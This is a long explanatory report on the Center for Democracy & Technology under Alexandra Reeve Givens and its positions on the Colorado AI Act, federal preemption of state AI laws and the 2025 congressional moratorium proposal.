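# Alexandra Reeve Givens and the Center for Democracy & Technology on state AI laws and federal preemption

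## Who Givens is, what CDT does, and how federal law can displace state law

Alexandra Reeve Givens is an American lawyer who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. Since 2024 she and her staff have taken part in a dispute over who should write the rules for artificial intelligence in the United States. Some states have passed their own AI laws, including Colorado, whose 2024 act covers software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Opponents of these laws want the federal government to override them, and in 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing them for ten years, a proposal CDT argued against.

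Givens began as a litigator at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. According to Just Security's biography, *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, she then served as chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, covering innovation and consumer protection, and later became the founding executive director of Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law & Policy. She worked in the Senate from 2011 through 2016, according to the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Alexandra Reeve Givens*. She took over CDT in 2020.

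### CDT and its money

CDT was founded in 1994, in the early days of the commercial internet. Its lawyers and technologists lobby legislators, file briefs in court and advise technology companies on their policies and products. In October 2023 it opened an AI Governance Lab, whose staff have experience building AI products and advise companies and lawmakers.

CDT has opposed some state technology laws. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes its briefs in two Supreme Court cases over Florida and Texas laws that would have forced social media companies to carry posts they would rather remove. CDT asked the Court to find that both laws violated the First Amendment. CDT does not support state power in general, so its later defense of state AI laws has to rest on what those laws do for people.

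Technology companies supply a good part of CDT's budget. CDT's *Financials* lists unaudited 2024 income of $10.5 million, including $5.8 million from foundations and $2.5 million from corporations. The corporate share was 24 percent, down from 29 percent the year before. (The tax filing in ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* lists total revenue of $11.3 million.) These percentages probably understate the companies' share, because CDT counts event income separately and its annual benefit, Tech Prom, raises about a million dollars from sponsors and guests. Google and Meta each gave $500,000 or more. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Uber each gave more than $100,000, OpenAI gave at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Employees of Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also sat on CDT's 2023 advisory council, alongside people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO,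 the trade union federation.

CDT says that donors have no influence over its projects or priorities. Pressed on this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Hurt Your Cause* (2023), Givens answered that the corporate gifts are unrestricted, that no single company dominates, and that companies know CDT will probably disagree with them more often than not. She gave the example of Apple, a longtime donor, which received a letter of protest from more than 90 organizations in a coalition led by CDT. The letter shows that CDT will publicly oppose a donor, but not whether the money affects which subjects CDT takes up or how hard it pushes. State AI laws put duties on companies that make and use AI, so any influence from such donors would probably push CDT to stay quiet rather than defend the states.

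### What worried Givens in 2023

Givens set out her view of AI harm before the argument over state laws began. On March 8, 2023, she testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Her written statement, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), focused on software that helps make decisions about individuals. She was concerned about its use in jobs, housing and lending, and in the systems that government agencies use to check identity, look for fraud and decide who qualifies for benefits. "The harms I worry about are evolutionary, not revolutionary," she told The Chronicle of Philanthropy later that year.

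She used hiring as her example. Vendors often study a company's successful employees and build a screening tool that looks for the same traits in applicants. If the company has mostly hired men, the tool can end up favoring men. Amazon dropped an experimental résumé screener after finding that it marked down applicants whose résumés mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams. In another case, a researcher answered part of an automated English-language video interview in German, and the tool still rated her a 73 percent personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the vendor explained that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice. Givens thought this suggested that the tool was unfit for its purpose and possibly illegal, since intonation varies with age, nationality and disability.

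She drew several lessons from hiring that explain much of what CDT later wanted from state law. A tool that many employers buy can shut the same people out of a whole sector, whereas a prejudiced recruiter does damage in one office. Applicants often don't know that software is assessing them, so they cannot challenge it, and regulators are not much better placed to do so. Employers lack good standards for judging what vendors tell them. The company that makes the tool, called the developer in later bills, is usually not the company that uses it, called the deployer. Givens argued that somebody has to test a system again in the setting where it is used, and that it was still unsettled who should be responsible for what.

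Her evidence on government agencies was stronger. From 2013 to 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS wrongly flagged between 20,000 and 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent. The state garnished claimants' wages and seized money from their bank accounts, and some claimants went bankrupt. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement after seven years of litigation. Givens also cited court rulings from Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia on software for allocating home care under Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. The courts found violations of due process because the tools contained errors, nobody could explain their results, and beneficiaries had no proper human review. Her hiring cases were an abandoned prototype and a single test interview, which are weak evidence of how often such tools go wrong.

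The people harmed in the benefits cases won under existing law, which supports the view that special AI statutes are unnecessary. But they won only after losing money they needed for rent or care. They also knew that an agency had cut them off, while a rejected job applicant may never learn there was anything to contest.

Givens therefore favored bills requiring developers of AI for high-risk settings to disclose how their tools are designed, test them, and share the analysis with an outside regulator. She named the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the impact-assessment provision of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which were then before Congress or about to return to it. She said agencies should offer people other ways to prove their identity and set clear standards for buying and auditing outside systems. She also reported advocates' calls for a quick human appeal before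 anyone loses wages over suspected fraud. She wanted regulators to enforce existing laws, since overselling an AI product may be a deceptive trade practice and a system with a disparate impact on a protected group may violate civil rights law. She said some uses would need further legislation because disclosure and testing would not be enough.

She was asking Congress and federal agencies for nearly all of this, and little of it involved state legislatures. By early 2026 the setting had changed. In Washingtonian's *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says* (2026), Givens named the same decisions as before (hiring, loans, public benefits) and again asked for transparency and rigorous testing, but she described the federal agencies that protect consumers and workers as "under sustained attack." She said CDT was working in "red and blue states" whose lawmakers wanted technical help with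 legislation. Her account of the harm had barely changed in three years, but the states had become a much more important place to address it, which is why federal power to override state laws matters so much to CDT.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption. Preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that it displaces certain state laws. In implied preemption, no such provision covers the state law in question, but a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace it.

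Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. In an invented example, one state requires employers to tell job applicants, ten days in advance, that software will help screen them, and to explain what the software measures. Other states have no such rule. Congress is considering a weaker national requirement that employers would meet just by telling applicants that they use screening software.

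If Congress enacts the national rule as a floor, states may require more, but if it enacts the rule as a ceiling, they may not. In the AI debate, "moratorium" has come to mean a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with no federal rules to replace them, so in this example Congress would drop the national notice. Applicants would fare as follows:

| What Congress enacts | Applicant in the strict state | Applicant in a state with no rule |
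|---|---|---|
| Floor | Ten days' notice and an explanation | Basic federal notice |
| Ceiling | Basic federal notice | Basic federal notice |
| Ten-year moratorium | No enforceable right to notice for ten years | No right to notice |

A ceiling reduces protections for applicants in the strict state but adds some for applicants elsewhere. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how demanding the federal rule is, and a person could reasonably prefer a strong ceiling to a weak floor. A moratorium adds no protections for applicants in either place. For employers, a floor leaves in place what supporters of preemption call a patchwork, many differing state laws that a company must follow at once, while a ceiling or a moratorium relieves them of it.

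Federal civil rights law would bind the employer in every row of the table, and an applicant who suspected discrimination could still sue under it. But as Givens described in 2023, an applicant who receives no notice may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

The statute's wording determines which row applies. A law that sets a ceiling might forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, a phrase that recurs in federal statutes. To set a floor, Congress would add a savings clause, which Duke University (2022) defines as a provision that limits a statute's preemptive effect. The clause's effect depends heavily on its exact wording.

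If Congress passed the notice rule without mentioning state law, an employer could obey both rules by giving the longer notice early, so the state law would survive the test that courts call impossibility. It would probably also survive field preemption, which applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as with nuclear safety. The main threat would be obstacle preemption, because a judge might conclude that Congress wanted one uniform notice nationwide and that the state's extra demands frustrated that aim. Implied preemption is possible even when a statute has an express preemption clause. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a car safety statute did not reach certain state-law claims, but that federal law displaced them by implication.

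Courts traditionally applied a presumption against preemption, reading a federal statute as leaving state law in place unless Congress had clearly intended otherwise. The Congressional Research Service found that the Supreme Court had applied the presumption unevenly in more recent cases, and that in 2016 it stopped applying it to express preemption clauses. States defending an AI law against such a clause therefore can't count on a judge to resolve doubts in their favor, and much of the dispute over federal AI bills has been about single phrases.

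The debate over how far Congress should preempt state law is much older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption cite the value of uniform rules for national businesses and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents argue that states can try different policies, that citizens have more say over a state legislature, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook.

### Who can preempt

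All of this assumes that Congress has acted. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to "the Laws of the United States," which Congress makes. A federal agency can preempt state law through its regulations, but only with power that Congress has given it. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from a legal advocacy group, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. In the invented example, a labor regulator that thought the strict state's notice law unwise could not cancel it without a statute giving the regulator authority over the subject.

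An executive order can also displace state law only if it is valid, meaning it rests on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers, such as responsibility for running the executive branch. That responsibility seems unlikely to cover what a private employer tells job applicants. A president who wants to displace state AI laws therefore needs either a new act of Congress or an existing one that grants the power.

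CDT's Travis Hall put this more bluntly to the New York Times: "The president cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop." CDT repeated the remark in a December 2025 newsletter. It is slightly too strong, since an order that carries out a statute can preempt state law, but it is correct where no such statute exists.

As with Hall's remark, much of CDT's public argument on state AI laws came from its staff or from joint letters it signed with other groups, and less came from Givens by name. Givens runs CDT and its staff speak for it, so their statements are good evidence of its policy, but not of how she would phrase or rank the arguments herself. Joint letters are weaker evidence because every group that signs has to accept the text.

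## The Colorado AI Act and CDT's case for state rules on automated decisions, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a broad law on software that helps make important decisions about people. Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, required much of the disclosure and testing that Givens had asked Congress for a year earlier. The state never enforced it. Legislators postponed it in 2025, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

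### How the 2024 law worked

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Software was a substantial factor if its output helped somebody decide and could change the outcome. An employer could not avoid the law just by having a person approve that output.

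In a hypothetical case, a Denver company with 400 employees advertises for an accountant and buys software to rank the résumés. Its recruiter reads only the top 30. One applicant, a Colorado resident, ranks 212th, so the recruiter never sees her résumé. The software misread it and credited her with two years of experience instead of seven. It also marked her down for a gap in employment, a criterion that hurts women who took time off to raise children.

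Under the 2024 law, both the software's developer and the employer (the deployer) had to take reasonable care to protect the applicant from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer had to tell the employer what kind of data it had trained the software on, what the software's limitations were and how it had tested for bias. The employer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. In the assessment, the employer had to analyze whether the tool risked discriminating and record what it had done about that risk. A careful assessment would probably have caught the problem with employment gaps, but the applicant could not have read it. The employer kept it on file, and the attorney general could demand a copy but did not have to release it under the state's open records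 law. If the employer discovered that the tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

The employer also had to tell the applicant, before deciding, that it was using the software and describe it in plain language. After rejecting her, it had to give the main reasons, explain how much the software had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. She could then correct her years of experience and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The employment gap would have been harder for her to challenge, because an explanation of her rejection would not show how women as a group had fared.

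If the company had employed 30 people instead of 400, it could have skipped the risk program, the impact assessment and a public statement about its AI systems. To qualify, it would have had to use the tool as the developer intended, avoid training it on its own data, and share any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. It would still have owed the applicant reasonable care, notice, an explanation and an appeal.

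Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the applicant could complain to that office but could not sue under the act herself. She could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the employer's explanation might have given her some of the evidence she needed. A company that met the act's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense if it also followed a recognized risk management framework.

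### CDT's part in the negotiations

Givens does not appear to have commented publicly on the Colorado law herself. Matt Scherer, CDT's workers' rights counsel, was the organization's main voice on it. Interviewed for Connecticut Public's *In writing the country’s most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024), he said that companies had used automated systems in employment decisions for at least eight years, and that the public had too little insight into how. He was concerned that the act gave individuals no specific right to sue. He also said that unions and civil society groups worried that it lacked "enough teeth" to change companies' behavior.

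In August 2024 the speaker of the Colorado House, McCluskie (2024), appointed Scherer to a 26-member task force on revising the act, in a seat for a national nonprofit working on technology and civil rights. CDT gave a presentation in October and Scherer gave another in December. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) recorded broad agreement that the act should define consequential decisions more precisely and that its exemptions needed reworking. Members disagreed on the central questions: whether to keep the duty of care, what counted as a substantial factor, how to treat small businesses, whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before enforcement, and how appeals should work. The report made no substantive recommendation on any of these.

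A bill to amend the act followed in spring 2025 but failed. It would have postponed most of the law to January 2027 and, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), materially reduced the burden on businesses. It would also have given consumers fuller disclosures and a rewritten right of appeal. Scherer was unimpressed, saying that "industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

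Consumer Reports' two-page paper for legislators, *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), gives the fullest account of what CDT wanted. CDT wrote it with Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO, ACLU Colorado and the workers' rights group Towards Justice, according to Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*. It therefore represents the coalition's shared position, which may differ from CDT's own priorities.

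The coalition supported the act's requirements for notices, explanations, corrections, bias analysis and human review. It wanted clearer notices and a tighter exemption for any "narrow procedural task," a phrase the act left undefined. It also wanted companies to test for violations of consumer protection, labor and privacy law as well as discrimination law. For enforcement, it asked for either a private right to sue or more resources for the attorney general.

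The coalition also wanted to remove the rebuttable presumption, arguing that it would confuse discrimination claims and signal a lower standard for discrimination by algorithm. The first reason is weak, because the act applied the presumption only in enforcement by the attorney general. The coalition's positions on enforcement were also in some tension, since it listed the attorney general's exclusive authority among the features that kept burdens on business low, then asked legislators to consider ending that exclusivity.

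### The objections

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. He worried about its impact on the technology industry and wanted the rules to focus on software developers rather than on small companies using their products. He also preferred a national approach over a patchwork of state laws, an argument that Congress debated in 2025.

An opinion piece in The Colorado Sun (2026) cited an estimate that the act put $5.5 billion of Colorado's economic output and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. Nobody could check this forecast against experience because the state had not enforced the law. The coalition replied that the act applied only when AI was a substantial factor in an important decision, exempted many low-risk uses, and gave companies nearly two years to prepare. These are reasons to expect a smaller cost, but the coalition offered no estimate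 of its own.

The coalition pointed to the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees and to the developer's duty to give customers the information they needed. These provisions address much of Polis's concern about small firms, since a small employer could buy a tool without having to assess it. But the employer would still have had to explain rejections and hear appeals, which could take considerable time if hundreds of people applied for one job.

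Companies also complained that the duties were vague. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued in court that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The coalition agreed that parts of the act were unclear, but it was concerned about gaps that companies could use to avoid disclosure. Its proposal to drop the presumption would have left companies less certain of their duties, because "reasonable care" is an open-ended standard and the presumption gave them a list of steps that would normally satisfy it.

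Polis objected most deeply to the act's treatment of intent. According to the law firm Littler, he thought it departed from the traditional approach to discrimination because a company could be liable without meaning to discriminate. The résumé software's penalty for employment gaps, for example, falls harder on women, though nobody designed it to reject them. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and federal employment law already allows claims based on it. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so a difference in outcomes was not enough by itself. The act made a bigger change by requiring companies to look for the problem in advance and making developers share that duty. The coalition did not address Polis's point directly, but its position on the presumption was that discrimination by algorithm should meet the same standard as any other kind.

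### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

In August 2025 legislators moved the act's start date from February to June 2026 after intensive lobbying by business and technology groups, as Oduro (2025) of the research institute Data & Society recounted. The coalition had opposed any delay, arguing that it would reward companies for refusing to negotiate seriously while they lobbied Congress for a ten-year ban on such laws.

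xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Its six claims drew on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI said the act forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

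On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. President Trump had already criticized the Colorado law in an executive order. The department relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits how a state may treat people differently by race or sex. It objected to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and to a clause that exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarized the first objection as a claim that the act compelled developers to discriminate.

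The strength of the department's argument depends on how a company would comply. The résumé developer could stop penalizing employment gaps for all applicants, or it could add points to women's scores, which would treat applicants differently by sex. The argument fits the second remedy much better, but the act did not require that remedy. Still, a company afraid of liability might choose whichever change reduced the disparity fastest. The argument would also cast doubt on laws against disparate impact well beyond Colorado.

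The diversity clause was harder to defend. It excluded a system from the definition of algorithmic discrimination if a company used the system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A man excluded by such a tool could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, which the act left in place. But the act explicitly exempted one kind of discrimination from a duty that covered the rest. Legislators could have deleted the clause without weakening applicants' protections.

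The court did not rule on either argument before the legislature acted. xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it granted the request on April 27, according to the National Law Review. Weiser also said he would not enforce the old law that summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported.

Sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the original act's demise on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on AI policy, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. But the act was also in a weak position because the governor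 had wanted changes from the start and a task force could not agree on the duty of care.

The new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law removes the duties at the center of the suit, and the National Law Review thought this made many of the claims moot. But the court's order still lets xAI seek an injunction within 28 days of the attorney general's rulemaking, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) concluded that the pause left the start date uncertain.

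### The same applicant under the new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision systems that "materially influence" a consequential decision. This includes résumé software whose ranking determines which applications a recruiter reads.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Direct notice and a description of the software | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
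| After rejection | Main reasons, the software's contribution, and the data used | Description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days; data details on request |
| Incorrect data | Chance to correct it | Chance to correct facts, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Existing discrimination law only |
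| Impact assessment | Yearly, except at some small firms | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

She can still correct the record of her seven years of experience, and the employer now has a deadline for its explanation. If she gets a human review, it should be better, because the reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the software's ranking. But an employer with 3,000 applicants could now argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable, when it could hardly have argued before that doing so was technically impossible.

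The new law may also help her in court. It confirms that both the employer and the developer can be liable under state discrimination law, divides fault between them, and voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. It doesn't create a new right to sue, so she would still need evidence for a claim under existing law.

She loses the most protection over the employment gap. No one has to test the software for its effect on women before using it, and the employer no longer has to report discrimination that it discovers. Her file may contain no factual error beyond the years of experience, so correcting it would not expose the wider pattern. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* raised the same doubt about whether disclosure rules can prevent discrimination that people cannot see. The old law would have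 required companies to check for such discrimination, though they might have missed it because they would have been assessing themselves.

CDT appears not to have responded publicly to the new law, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) does not list it among the speakers at the Senate hearing on May 5. Its partners from the 2025 paper were divided. The ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, while Consumer Reports and Towards Justice asked for amendments. The director of the Colorado AFL-CIO belonged to a coalition that called itself "cautiously optimistic," according to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026).

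The new law made a few of the changes that CDT and its partners had asked for in the 2025 paper. It narrows the exemption for procedural tasks, which no longer covers software that makes predictions about people. It removes the presumption they disliked, but also the duty of care that the presumption belonged to. They had asked for broader testing and got none. For enforcement, they had wanted either private lawsuits or more resources for the attorney general. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

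## The ten-year moratorium and CDT's opposition to it, May to July 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Colorado's act was then less than a year from taking effect. Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that requires only a simple majority. Senators rewrote the ban several times in June, and CDT opposed every version. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

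### What the House bill barred

The ban was section 43201(c) of the bill, attached to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). The ban would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." The bill defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making."

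That definition covered résumé-ranking software and much simpler tools. In Hendrix (2025), *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, CDT's Matt Scherer said it would cover software for scheduling meetings or shipping goods. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, replied that the breadth mattered little because the only question was whether a state law singled out AI. But the words "otherwise regulating" were not limited to laws that singled out AI.

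To be exempt, a law had to meet three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permitting in a way that helped people adopt it.
- It could put no substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable technology "in the same manner."
- Any fee had to be reasonable and the same for AI as for comparable technology.

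The bill also spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

The Colorado AI Act would have failed this test because it put duties on AI systems that other software did not face. Haykel rated the act "likely" to be void in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025). Haykel worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium alongside CDT, but the moratorium's supporters read the bill the same way, and Chilson welcomed that result. A rejected job applicant in Denver would have had no enforceable right under the act to notice, an explanation or an appeal until 2035.

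A state law against sex discrimination in hiring is a harder case. Suppose a woman sues under it because résumé software penalizes gaps in employment. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that such a law regulates AI, just as a speed limit regulates trucks without mentioning them. The law treats every hiring method alike, so it meets the second condition, but nobody wrote it to help companies adopt AI, so it fails the first. Venzke pointed out that the word "and" joined the conditions, so a law had to satisfy all of them.

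The fullest reply was *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). They maintained that general laws would survive if they treated AI like comparable technology. They also suggested that courts might resolve doubts in the states' favor under the presumption against preemption, though they acknowledged debate over whether it applied. The presumption offered little protection, since the Supreme Court no longer applied it to clauses like this one. They could have made a stronger argument, that Venzke's reading would have left the exemption for general laws protecting almost nothing, a result judges usually avoid. The drafters probably meant what supporters said they did, but the text they wrote probably fit Venzke's reading better. An employer facing a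 large discrimination claim would have had good reason to test the point in court.

States also regulate their own use of AI. New Hampshire forbids its agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Haykel thought this law would probably survive the moratorium because it did not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. That may be too confident, since agencies often buy software from companies in other states. Haykel was less sure about a Maine law on officials' use of facial recognition, partly because it also restricts agreements with outside parties. Even so, the moratorium would not have forced an agency to use software it didn't want, and residents could still have brought due process claims under the federal Constitution.

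### The Senate versions

The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The Institute for Law & AI considered the House ban clearly incompatible with it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban. His June 5 version made it a condition of receiving money from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program that funds states to extend internet service. Roll Call (2025) reported that a committee aide confirmed the Byrd rule had prompted the change.

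| Version | Length | How it bound states | Generally applicable laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Doubtful, because of the "and" |
| Senate committee, June 5 | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money | Still doubtful; exemption for criminal penalties removed |
| Cruz's revision, June 25 | 10 years | Condition on a new $500 million, with some risk to older BEAD money | Apparently exempt |
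| Cruz and Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | Still linked to broadband money | Exempt unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The June 25 revision fixed much of the problem Venzke had found. Cruz's office added "or" between the exceptions, which appeared to let states enforce general laws against AI companies, according to *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (Brody, 2025).

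Four days later Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and recording artists. The deal halved the length of the ban and named laws on those subjects among the exemptions. But the Institute for Law & AI noted that even the named laws lost their exemption if they imposed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. If a state barred social media companies from using certain recommendation algorithms on minors, for example, a company could call the burden disproportionate because the law's whole purpose would be to restrict the algorithm. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the wording as a clarification that named some of the general laws already exempt.

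CDT warned that the burden test could cause a flood of litigation and a different kind of patchwork, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The objection was sound, because judges would have had to weigh each law's burden separately and companies would have waited years to learn which laws they had to follow. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring the amendment that removed the moratorium.

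### CDT's case

On May 19 CDT signed a joint letter to House leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which the National Consumer Law Center published. On June 12 it joined the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) in a letter to senators. On June 25 it signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), an updated version of the May letter. By signing these letters, CDT opposed some of its own donors. The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

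The letters' central argument was that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI protections, so a ban on state laws would leave a gap. Givens made the same argument. At a digital policy retreat, she called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass" and distinguished it from an attempt to harmonize state rules, IAPP reported.

Frazier and Thierer answered that companies would still have to obey federal law and general state law. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden: "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." They also noted that Congress could pass new AI laws during the ten years. These points refute the letters' most sweeping claims, such as the description of the ban as "total immunity." But existing laws don't help people who lack the information to use them. Frazier and Thierer had no answer to CDT's best argument, made in the May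 and June 25 letters, that without transparency into AI systems, states would often find it virtually impossible to enforce their general laws.

CDT and its allies also argued that the harms were already well documented. They cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, biased decisions in health care, and deepfakes of women and girls. The Leadership Conference letter added that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. In Tech Policy Press, CDT's Ariana Aboulafia and Travis Hall wrote that the moratorium would harm people with disabilities by blocking rules such as Colorado's transparency requirements for high-risk systems. These examples establish that the harms happen, but not how often, or whether the state laws at risk would have prevented them. Supporters mostly accepted that AI could do harm and argued that general laws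 already covered it, which is a fair reply for fraud but a weaker one for discrimination that victims cannot see.

The June 12 letter warned that the moratorium could inhibit enforcement of state civil rights laws. The "and" made that concern reasonable at the time. CDT repeated it on June 26 in its newsletter, *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), but it was weaker by then because Cruz's office had added the "or" the day before. The burden test then made the concern stronger again. AI provisions inside civil rights statutes were at risk throughout. Illinois had amended its Human Rights Act to require employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and Haykel thought that amendment would probably be void.

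CDT's Eric Null argued in the newsletter that states would have to choose between broadband money for their communities and protecting residents from AI harms. Cruz's committee replied that the pause was voluntary and applied only to states that took a share of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. But the Institute for Law & AI found that a state that accepted any of the new money and later violated the moratorium, even by accident, could lose all the BEAD money it had already been promised. The choice Null described was therefore real, though a state that refused the new money would have faced much less risk. He overstated the effect when he added that AI companies in participating states would have "no accountability" under state or federal law, because the moratorium did not change federal law.

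The case was weakest on trust. The May and June 25 letters asserted that people will benefit from AI only if they have a reason to trust it, and that protecting the public had encouraged innovation during the industrial revolution and after the invention of the automobile. They gave no evidence for either claim. Frazier and Thierer cited the early internet, which grew quickly while Congress held back from regulating it. Neither side's examples show what would have happened under the opposite policy.

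### The patchwork argument

Supporters worried mainly about the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Thierer warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks," citing more than 1,000 pending AI measures. In *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, argued that conflicting state rules would hold American companies back in a race with China.

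The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since most bills never become law. Frazier and Thierer pointed more usefully to New York and Illinois, which were each considering safety rules for AI developers. Each bill would have required its own reports and regular outside audits. Frazier and Thierer argued that such costs add up, especially for smaller labs and startups. This is duplicated work more than conflicting orders, but it still costs money, and a small company has fewer customers to spread that cost over.

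Six state attorneys general said these fears were overstated because states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild (2025). Experience with privacy law partly supports their view. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said at the retreat where Givens spoke that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because the laws shared many concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way. Colorado's later experience supports his doubt, since companies there prepared for an act that the legislature postponed and then replaced.

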